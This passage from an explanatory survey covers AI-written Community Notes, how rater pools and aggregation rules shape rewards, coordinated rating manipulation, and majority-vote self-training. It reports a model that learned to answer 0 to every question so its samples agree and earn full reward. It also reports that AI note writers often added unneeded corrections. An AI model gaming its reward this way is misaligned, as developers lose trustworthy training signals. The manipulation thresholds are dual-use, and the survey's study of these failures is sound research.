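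The AI notes were shown less often than the human notes (13.1% against 18.0%) and were also marked not helpful less often (1.1% against 4.1%). Timing affected these results because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI note. Across the whole study, the median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51.

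Li and Bakker therefore also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference in how many reached helpful status was too small to be reliable. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%, a small but real advantage for the AI notes.

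Their analysis of individual ratings also found that the advantage depended on the rater's viewpoint. After adjusting for differences between notes and between raters, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Another version of the analysis treats viewpoint as a continuous scale and estimates the AI advantage at viewpoint f as

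0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The AI notes' estimated advantage over the human notes is 0.104 for a neutral rater and falls to zero at about +0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left. This implies that raters further out would prefer the human notes, although the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The bridging score estimates approval from a neutral rater, which is close to where the AI notes' advantage is greatest. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that approval has risen equally on both sides.

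The experiment also makes it harder to attribute the Community Writer's success to training, because a prompted model with a research step and a few checks already wrote notes that people rated at least as highly as human notes. CN Grok would have to beat a well-prompted model to show that learning from ratings adds something.

### Why other comparisons favour AI more strongly

Two larger analyses compared AI notes with all human notes on the platform. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts, about 7% of all notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. R Street, a think tank, uses the results to argue against European-style content regulation. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for February to May 2026. The table shows the share of notes that reached helpful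 status in each study.

| Study | AI notes | Human notes | Human notes from the AI writers' posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | Yes |
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% | No |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% | No |

The AI rates are fairly close across the studies, but human notes did twice as well in the study that counted only those on posts the AI writer had also covered. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including ones that few others will see. People can also submit notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which AI writers can't. Much of the gap in the two larger studies may therefore come from the choice of posts rather than the quality of the notes.

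R Street also found that, among notes that had received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Counting only these notes avoids treating others as failures just because few people had rated them. But a writer could raise its score by deleting notes before raters rejected them, and the measure still doesn't compare AI and human notes on the same posts.

Studies by R Street and by Li and Bakker found that AI writers often corrected posts that didn't need correcting. In R Street's data, raters said a correction was unnecessary in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings for AI notes and 42.4% of those for human notes. Typical examples were factually accurate notes on jokes or entertainment clips. In Li and Bakker's study, raters made fewer complaints about bias and unreliable sources for AI notes than for human notes, but more complaints that the note was unnecessary.

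A reward based on the note's intercept wouldn't fully solve this problem, because it doesn't set a reward for writing no note. If that reward were zero, the policy would get more reward by writing whenever it expected an intercept even slightly above zero, although a note usually needs 0.40 to be shown. Setting the reward for writing no note at 0.40 would make the policy write only when it expected to reach that threshold, provided its predictions were accurate.

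### When raters suggest changes

Ratings show whether people like a note but not how to improve it. Li and colleagues suggested that raters' written explanations could guide an immediate revision and serve as training data. In February 2026 X introduced a form of immediate revision called Collaborative Notes. A language model drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the model decides whether to write a new version, with no change to its weights.

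De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. The model used 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a personal value judgement. This could help keep notes neutral, but it also means objections based on values rarely affect the wording.

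The final version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Some of this improvement might have happened without useful feedback. X replaces poorly rated notes more readily than well-rated ones, and a higher score will tend to follow an unusually low first one. Only 41% of the people who rated the first version returned to rate the second, so a change in score could also reflect a change of raters.

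In 285 revisions with at least one suggestion, challenges to a claim were associated with an extra gain of 0.085 in the bridging score. Suggestions from people with more extreme viewpoints were associated with a gain that was 0.034 smaller. These correlations may not be causal, because the researchers didn't assign suggestions at random.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, far below the rates for ordinary AI and human notes. A shortage of ratings probably explains much of the difference. Even counting everyone who rated any version, the median collaborative note had five raters, about half the number a note generally needs before it is shown.

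## Whose agreement is counted, and how ratings go wrong

Community Notes ratings come from volunteers who mostly choose which notes to rate. Developers can recruit raters in other ways, and the method they choose can change which output wins even if the formula stays the same. It also affects how easily a minority of raters can distort the score.

### Volunteers, paid panels and representative samples

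Volunteers had submitted 126.9 million ratings to X by late January 2025. Joining takes little effort. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, among other things, and Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar sign-up for Meta's version.

But volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that affect the score. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that contributors often want to correct their ideological opponents. It also reports that note writers whose notes never appear are less likely to keep contributing. In early 2023, 63% of note writers were still active six months after their first note, but by late 2024 only 44% were. If one side's notes are less likely to appear, the pool may gradually lose people from that side.

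Paid raters give a developer more control, because the developer can assign items instead of letting people pick the ones they feel strongly about. But according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many of the preference judgements used to tune models come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. PRISM, a dataset from a project begun at the University of Oxford, drew on a broader pool of paid workers from 33 countries. Still, they were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses their answers, counts only one African country and two South American ones.

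A representative sample matches a population on chosen traits. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to each country's population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. For a separate preference dataset, the team balanced its annotators on age, gender and ethnicity.

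The right sample depends on the aggregation rule. To estimate mean approval in a country, a developer should include each group in proportion to its size. But a representative sample of 1,000 people contains only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If half of the group approves of an output, the estimate from 20 people has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Under a minimum or product rule, that error could determine which output scores highest, so a developer using either rule needs extra raters from small groups.

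Even a perfect sample of raters can judge only the outputs it sees. The YouGov participants chose among answers written to express different values, while the researchers tested what 21 language models wrote for the same prompts. In English, the models' answers matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from one model included at least one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, that share rose to 60%. If all four answers are secular, religious and secular raters may pick the same one, and the agreement score will be higher than it would have been with a wider choice.

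### Declared groups and inferred groups

Measuring agreement across declared groups can miss a disagreement that cuts across them. Suppose 90% of religious people and 10% of secular people approve of an answer, and every country is half religious and half secular. Approval is then 50% in every country, so a minimum or product over countries gives this answer the same score as one that half of religious people and half of secular people approve of. The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggests this problem is real. In each of the five countries, the most common position was near the middle, but a substantial share of people held each combination of traditional or secular values with an emphasis on security or self-expression.

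Grouping people by their past ratings, as Community Notes does, can avoid this. Baxter and colleagues add that the bridging algorithm almost works better on polarising topics, since people who disagree about most things tend to agree only on accurate notes. However, the inferred viewpoints are reliable only if people rate honestly. Nobody can check whether a history of clicks reflects what a person thinks, whereas a polling company can check someone's age or region.

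### How one group changes the winner

In the earlier example, group X approves statement A at 0.95 and B at 0.65, while group Y approves A at 0.20 and B at 0.60. This version adds a group Z that approves A at 0.90 and B at 0.30. Each group counts equally.

| Rule | Winner with X and Y | Winner with X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | B (0.63 to 0.58) | A (0.68 to 0.52) |
| Product | B (0.39 to 0.19) | A (0.17 to 0.12) |
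| Minimum | B (0.60 to 0.20) | B (0.30 to 0.20) |
| At least 0.5 in every group | B | Neither |

Adding Z reverses the result under the mean and the product, even though nobody in X or Y has changed their mind. If the developer then removes Y, A wins under every rule, including the minimum. A developer who decides that Y or Z is too small to count, or doesn't think to recruit it, therefore settles the outcome before collecting any ratings.

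The last rule in the table is a veto, which lets any group, whatever its size, block a statement by rating it below 0.5. This favours groups that are content with no statement at all, because they lose nothing by refusing. They can hold out until the wording suits them, while groups that need a statement have to give way.

The bridging score works partly like a veto. Selvam and colleagues calculate with both the global intercept and the rater's leniency fixed at 0.17. With those values, and before any penalties, a note needs an average approval of 74% from two camps equally far from the centre to score 0.40. Even if one camp approves unanimously, the other must reach 48%, so opposition from just over half of either camp can keep a note off X. X also explicitly requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

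DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* gives an example from June 2026. Posts claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. People and AI writers submitted more than 50 notes explaining that this was false. None reached consensus, and DiResta says a lack of ratings wasn't the cause.

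Baxter and colleagues defend the refusal to show such notes. They argue that if people who usually disagree don't agree that a note is helpful, it may not change any minds, and showing it could reduce trust in the whole system. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, offers some support for this. It finds that people across the political spectrum widely trust the notes, but that consensus is often hard to reach on politically charged content. The defence is reasonable for a display rule but works less well for a reward, because a policy would get the same low score for an accurate note that one side refuses to accept as for a mediocre note.

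### Most notes never get a verdict

Selvam and colleagues analysed a January 2025 snapshot of 1.85 million notes. Only 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 4.0% "not helpful". The other 88.1% were marked "Needs More Ratings", and most will stay that way because X locks a note's status after two weeks.

The label "Needs More Ratings" is misleading, because it includes notes that plenty of people have rated without agreeing. The data contain an average of about 69 ratings per note, though many notes have very few. Columbia Journalism Review describes the label as a limbo for notes on which raters can't reach a consensus. A developer who treated all these notes as failures would therefore group together at least three kinds: poor notes, notes that few people saw, and good notes on divisive subjects. A policy trained on that label could raise its reward just by avoiding divisive subjects.

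Switching from final verdicts to individual ratings doesn't fill the gaps in the data. Simulations by Truong and colleagues, which ran X's published algorithm on ratings of notes whose true helpfulness was known, give some idea of how much these gaps matter. When 2,000 raters each rated the same 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings distributed as on X, where each rater rates a tiny fraction of the notes, it failed to publish 30–40%, even though every rater was honest and neither raters nor notes were polarised. The two tests also differed in how much the notes varied in quality, so sparse ratings may not account for the whole increase.

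Missing ratings are expensive to fill in for any dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons, but only slightly more than 2,500 sets of answers have ten or more annotators.

### When raters vote down good notes

The same simulation tested what happens if some raters deliberately reject helpful notes. It had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. A "bad" rater rated unhelpful notes honestly but, for notes good enough to publish, swapped the probabilities of answering "helpful" and "not helpful".

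When bad raters acted independently, the algorithm worked fairly well as long as they made up less than about 10% of raters. At about 12%, if they rated badly every time, it published only unhelpful notes. When bad raters instead targeted helpful notes from one side of the viewpoint scale, it took about 20% to suppress all of them. The share of that side's notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. If raters were polarised or mostly rated one side's notes, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

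Truong and colleagues blame the filter that removes raters whose judgements often differ from the final verdicts. It caught most bad raters until they made up about 12% of raters, when they began to change the verdicts and so no longer looked like outliers. But Truong and colleagues also report that turning the filter off made little difference to the results, so its failure can't be the whole explanation.

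The threshold may be another reason. With the simulation's average values for μ and leniency (0.17 and 0.25), a note that everyone rates "helpful" scores at most 0.58 before penalties. If 12% of raters reject it, the score falls to 0.46, and the penalties could easily take it below the 0.40 threshold. This rough calculation ignores how the model adjusts its estimate of each rater's leniency, but it shows that even an excellent note has little margin above the threshold.

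Several assumptions make the 12% figure look worse than the risk on X:

- The bad raters recognise every helpful note without error. Real ones would have to guess.
- They are 12% of all raters and rate as much as anyone else. X had about 1.15 million raters in the data behind the simulation, so 12% would be some 138,000 people, though far fewer would be needed within one country or language.
- The team ran only the core of the algorithm. According to the notes published with the code, osome-iu's *Vulnerabilities of X's Community Notes to rater bias and manipulation*, they disabled several other parts, including one that models low-diligence rating and one that looks for similarities in which posts people choose to rate.

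Other assumptions favour the algorithm. The simulated raters differ along a single viewpoint dimension, which matches the algorithm's model, and the main test has no polarisation. The 12% figure comes from one run per setting, so the exact breaking point is uncertain, whereas the results for targeted suppression are averages over 100 runs. The team matched the mix of ratings on X but not the share of notes that are published. When all the raters were honest, about 20% of simulated notes were published, more than twice the rate on X.

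X's team doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, cite the simulation as concurrent work without disputing its numbers. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the core formula has a tipping point, but weak evidence of where that point is in the full system.

Manipulation also appears to have happened outside the laboratory at least once. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* reports that a coordinated effort seems to have reduced the number of visible notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party. Indicator could not establish who was behind it, and says it may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

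### Lifting weak notes, and X's defence

Manipulation can also make a poor note look as if opposing sides support it. In a 2026 ICML paper, Selvam and colleagues estimated that coordinated accounts could lift up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median over the publication threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. Under a more restrictive assumption about the accounts, the figure was 7.0%.

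The risk is mainly to notes that were already fairly close to the threshold. Only about 1% of notes in the bottom quarter could be lifted this way, and none that raters had clearly rejected. The researchers calculated these figures from past data and did not manipulate live notes. They studied the core algorithm alone, without X's other safeguards, and assumed that nobody else would rate the note afterwards. On X, a note that appears publicly attracts more ratings and can lose its status again.

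X responded by adding a check based on a population sample. Contributors rate many notes they come across or seek out, but X also invites people to rate particular notes. It now calculates a second score from the invited ratings alone, and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. Someone who wants to promote a note can't choose to be invited to rate it. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same effect.

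They say this keeps rating open to everyone and doesn't slow notes down, unlike a higher threshold or stricter identity checks. But X has to persuade enough invited people to respond, and a small sample is noisy. For a note that 90% of contributors would find helpful, the average of ten invited ratings has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. X must therefore either tolerate large gaps between the scores, which leaves room for manipulation, or hold back some good notes by chance. The check protects against targeted rating, but the people who respond are still volunteers, so it doesn't make the score representative of X's users.

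It can't help a good note that raters have voted down either, because it can only block notes. The rule requiring support from both sides has the same limitation. X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar and can discard those ratings, which could protect good notes as well as stop bad ones.

### What a policy learns from distorted ratings

On X, distorted ratings affect the notes that people rated. If the ratings also train a policy, they affect every note it writes afterwards. Suppose hostile raters lower the reward by 0.1 for notes that correct one political side, although these notes are as good as the others. In the exact solution to the penalised objective described earlier, the odds of the policy writing such a note instead of another kind fall by a factor of exp(0.1/β), or about 7.4 at β = 0.05. The policy's average reward rises as this happens, so the developer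 would see the change as an improvement.

The training procedure cannot identify the cause. A reward model fitted to the ratings would learn to predict lower helpfulness for notes like these, even on new posts that the hostile raters never saw. The mistake is also harder to correct than on a platform such as X, which can discard suspicious ratings and recalculate a note's score. A developer who discovers the problem after training has to remove the ratings, refit the reward model and retrain the policy.

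X's safeguards protect a training set only if the developer applies them to it. Several of them determine whether X displays a note but leave the individual ratings in place. Li and colleagues propose training a reward model on those individual ratings, so the model could still learn from "helpful" ratings on a note that X had blocked for likely manipulation.

One precaution is to train on invited ratings where there are enough of them. Another is to pay a balanced panel to rate a random sample of the policy's notes, and compare the panel's ratings with the predicted ones for each topic and viewpoint. A gap that appears only for notes correcting one side would suggest the volunteers' ratings are distorted, although this comparison would miss any bias the panel shares with the volunteers.

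## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

To avoid unreliable raters, a developer can reward agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each sample with that answer receives a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. This is called the majority-vote reward, although the most common answer doesn't need more than half the votes. A program has to be able to tell whether two answers match, so most experiments use maths and science questions that end in a number, a formula or a multiple-choice letter.

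### Training on a test without its answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method as test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL* (2025). They trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. For each question, the model generated 64 samples. All 64 counted in the vote, and 32 were used for the update. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of a single sample before and after training. AIME and AMC are school maths competitions, MATH-500 is a set of similar problems, and GPQA asks graduate-level science questions.

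| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

After training, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than a vote among 64 answers from the original model. This is surprising because a model that only learned to give its usual answer more reliably could at best match the original vote. On MATH-500, the gains came close to those from training on the correct answers.

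The gains vary a lot between models and are largest for Qwen models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite research in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones, and note that such techniques often fail on other model families. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with the votes.

Early in training on AIME, the vote picked the correct answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 5, and ten samples give 7, 7, 7, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The vote makes 7 the label, so the three 7s and the 5 get the wrong reward, but the other six answers correctly get 0. The method can tolerate bad labels if the wrong answers are scattered, and on AIME the most common answer made up only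 16.6% of the original model's samples.

However, the 92% makes the vote look better than it is. If about 13% of samples are correct, giving every sample a 0 would be right 87% of the time and teach the model nothing. The few samples that wrongly earn a 1 also affect the update disproportionately because of how the training algorithm scales rewards.

### How the vote becomes an update

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each sample's reward with the rewards of the other samples for the same question:

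advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Let v be the share of samples that gave the majority answer. The mean reward is then v, and the variance is v(1 − v)² + (1 − v)v², which simplifies to v(1 − v). The advantages are

supporters: (1 − v) / √(v(1 − v)) = √((1 − v)/v)
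dissenters: (0 − v) / √(v(1 − v)) = −√(v/(1 − v))

| Majority share v | Each supporter | Each dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | −9.95 |

In the ten-sample example, v is 0.3. Each 7 gets +1.53, and every other answer, including the correct 5, gets −0.65.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) derives these formulas and argues that the growing penalty on dissent makes training collapse onto a single answer. But the number of samples limits the penalty. One dissenting answer among eight gets −√7, or about −2.65. The total weight on each side, √(v(1 − v)), also shrinks as agreement grows, from 0.5 at an even split to 0.3 at v = 0.9.

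The more basic problem is that the formula always favours the leading answer, right or wrong. Once every sample agrees, all the advantages are 0, and the reward does nothing to change the model's answer.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this, because a larger vote more reliably picks the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote picks the right answer about 27% of the time with nine samples, but only about 5% of the time with 64.

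### Answering 0 to everything

Rahman and colleagues tested the majority-vote reward on several models and subjects, using 1,024 training questions. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on maths, made lasting improvements. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on maths, its training reward rose while its test performance fell.

When trained on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first and then collapsed after about 500 updates. Rahman and colleagues print two of its answers from update 846. One question asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration, and the other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel turning against friction. The model's working contained the correct results, 68.4 g and τ₀/k, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. All the samples for each question agreed on 0, so the reward was 1.0.

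The model could evidently still solve these problems, but it had learned that giving the same answer to every question guaranteed agreement. A developer who tracked only the training reward would have seen a perfect score, so even a method that trains without labels needs some questions with known answers for testing.

### Why wrong votes can still help

The argument about 60–40 splits treats each question separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this is a mistake, because each update combines the effects of all the questions in a batch and changes weights that those questions share. They found that, with batches of practical size, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

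The size of a combined push depends on how well the individual pushes line up. For B pushes of length 1 with an average alignment of ρ, the combined length is

√(B · (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

If 256 pushes have no common direction (ρ = 0), their combined length is 16. With ρ = 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured for correct labels, it is about 40. The effect of correct labels therefore increasingly outweighs that of unrelated errors as batches grow. But a larger batch doesn't remove errors that share a direction, as with the shared errors of a reward-model ensemble.

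To test this, the researchers calculated updates from the same samples using different rewards, then measured the cosine between each update and the one from rewarding correct answers. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. They corrected it for the noise from using a limited number of questions, so estimates can slightly exceed 1. The table shows their results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

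| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, so its errors all favoured short answers. Random flips at the same error rate did not change the direction. The cosine for the majority vote was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models tested.

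This also helps explain how a model can do better than its original vote. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model must have learned something from other problems that helped with these.

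Training with votes still worked less well than training with correct answers. On MATH-500, the share of problems with a correct majority rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 updates with votes, and to 84.5% with correct answers. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors in successive updates were slightly related, so they built up a little faster than independent errors would.

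### What separates progress from collapse

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the field has no formal framework for when a model's own labels are reliable. The results of Wilson and colleagues suggest that a useful criterion is whether the errors are specific to each question. Answering 0 to every question fails this criterion completely, because the same change in behaviour raises agreement on all of them. The criterion also implies that voting will amplify a misconception that affects many questions.

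The length of training and the variety of questions matter too. Wilson and colleagues studied 20 updates on batches of 256 questions. The collapse that Rahman and colleagues observed came much later and after much more repetition, since 500 updates on batches of 64 take a model through a set of 1,024 questions about 31 times. Wilson and colleagues expect repetition to cause problems, because errors on the same questions can accumulate.

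Repetition alone doesn't always cause collapse, though. Zuo and colleagues reported large gains after training for 80 episodes on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate at a batch size of roughly 40 to 50, larger than this whole dataset, so their account doesn't fully explain the best-known result for this method.

The results also depend on what the model already knows. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers in the training labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. On maths and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels replaced, but Llama models got worse once 50% were replaced.

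Those wrong labels stayed the same throughout training, so switching every answer to 0 wouldn't have earned a reward. With majority voting, the labels change as the model does, so that switch could earn one. Freezing the labels would prevent this, but Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model, though nearly as accurate as current ones, produced far less of the useful update. Keeping labels current therefore gives a better signal in the short term but increases the risk of collapse later.

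### Proving an answer before rewarding it

Some remedies adjust the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding a majority answer only if it meets strict consensus criteria, and using negative labels to rule out other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a 34–33–33 split and a 90–5–5 split can produce the same label, which hides how the votes were spread. These changes help with weak majorities, but a unanimous answer of 0 would pass any agreement threshold.

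Other methods check the answer with something outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and uses a tool to check answers. JURY-RL is more demanding and requires a formal proof. It works as follows:

1. The model writes eight samples, and the commonest answer becomes the candidate.
2. A separate system translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and looks for a proof.
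3. If the proof succeeds, samples that gave the candidate earn 1 and the others earn 0.
4. If it fails, a fallback reward applies.

The fallback is necessary because giving every sample 0 would make all the advantages 0, and the model would learn nothing from the question. It gives the unproven majority a small penalty and scores each remaining sample by how common its answer is among the other remaining samples. If the majority's share of the samples is α, each majority sample gets −cα + cα², where c is 0.01 in the experiments. Every other sample gets α(z − z̄) + cα², where z is the share of the other non-majority samples that gave the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z.

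Suppose four of eight samples give answer A, three give B and one gives C, and the system can't prove A. Each A sample gets a reward of −0.0025, each B sample gets 0.086 and the C sample gets −0.248. The fallback is still a kind of vote, since it rewards B, the second most common answer, and penalises C about a hundred times as heavily as A.

The fallback works differently when agreement is nearly complete. If seven samples give A and one gives B, the rewards are tiny, but GRPO rescales them so that B gets an advantage of +2.65 and each A gets −0.38, the reverse of an ordinary majority vote. This can help correct a false consensus, but it would also penalize a correct answer that the system failed to prove, and the system missed 12% of correct answers. If all eight samples agree, the fallback gives no signal.

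Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 maths problems. The table shows the models' average scores on nine benchmarks for maths, code, instruction-following and general knowledge.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise 0 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
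| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Correct answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL did better than majority voting on all three models and about as well as training on correct answers, but the fourth row gives reason to doubt how precise these comparisons are. Its rule rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, which makes it identical to plain majority voting as Chen and colleagues define the two rewards. They interpret its lower scores as a sign that rewarding an unproven majority speeds up collapse. But if the rules are identical, the gaps of 4.4 and 7.3 points on the Qwen models must come from variation between runs or a difference in implementation. JURY-RL's lead over majority voting is smaller than either gap, at 0.9 to 2.8 points.

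The system can also accept wrong answers, because Lean checks only the proof of the translated statement, and the translation can misrepresent the original problem. Of the answers that the system accepted on the training set, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge.

### Checking whether the reasoning leads to the answer

The model that answered 0 had correct working that led to a different answer, so a reward that considered the working might have caught the mismatch. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that answering 0 to every maths problem can fool a majority vote, and they propose such a reward, called CoVo.

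At each step of a sample's reasoning, CoVo measures how likely the model would be to give each of the final answers found among the samples. Consistency is the share of steps at which the sample's own final answer is the most likely. Volatility is the position of the last step at which another answer was more likely, divided by the number of steps. For example, if a sample has ten steps, numbered from 0, and another answer is more likely at steps 0 and 3, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.3. In tests on maths and general-knowledge questions, correct samples tended to settle on their answer early, while incorrect ones wavered for longer.

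The reward averages over all samples with the same final answer, so a popular answer doesn't earn more just for being popular. The simplest version is consistency minus volatility, which is 0.5 in the example. To reduce the effect of outliers, the researchers represent each sample as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, and reward the length of the average arrow. Oddly, if all samples with the same answer waver until the same late point, their arrows point the same way, and the reward is no lower than if they had all settled early.

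After training with CoVo, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on MATH-500, up from 47.0%. GRPO with correct answers reached 51.8%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2% with CoVo, compared with 65.4% for the original model with worked examples in its prompt.

These results are promising, but the measure needs at least two different answers to compare. If every sample gives the answer 0, then 0 is the most likely answer at every step by default. Zhang, Yao and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable reasoning to keep the answers varied, but it has to work before the answers all become the same. A model that reasons consistently from a false assumption would also score well.

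Developers can also improve a model's reasoning before they start using votes as rewards. Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether each sample's working supported its answer, and found that models whose working often didn't support their answers learned less from weak rewards. They then trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 43,500 worked solutions. It then made modest gains with majority voting, and larger ones if it had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of maths text. The standard instruction-tuned version made no gains. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't work either.

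### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction rewards an answer for the information it gives about someone else's answer. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody can check the reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

The method takes answers to the same question from several participants, two at a time. One is the source and the other is the target. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's answer. The source's score is

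log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.9 both before and after reading the source's answer, the source earns nothing. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the source earns ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the source loses about 0.22. Each participant takes a turn as source and target with every other, and its score is an average. The expert earns more when it gives a higher probability to the target's actual answer, which encourages it to report its real estimates.

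This removes the incentive to answer 0 to everything. An expert that has learned to expect 0 gives 0 a probability close to 1 from the start, so another 0 adds almost nothing.

The main theorem, which Qiu and colleagues take from earlier work, is that honest answers from all participants and honest estimates from all experts form an equilibrium, so no one can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree in advance on how likely each combination of honest answers is.

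Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a second theorem for priors that differ. With enough participants and experts from the same population, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, so nobody gains more than a small amount, ε, by deviating. The number required of each is

(16K/ε) · log(K/ε + |𝒜|/δ)

where K is a bound on how much probabilities can vary within and between priors, |𝒜| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a multiple-choice question with four options, K = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,470 participants and as many experts. (These values are only for illustration.) Fewer might be enough in practice, but the training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem offers it little support.

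### Results and the risk of collusion

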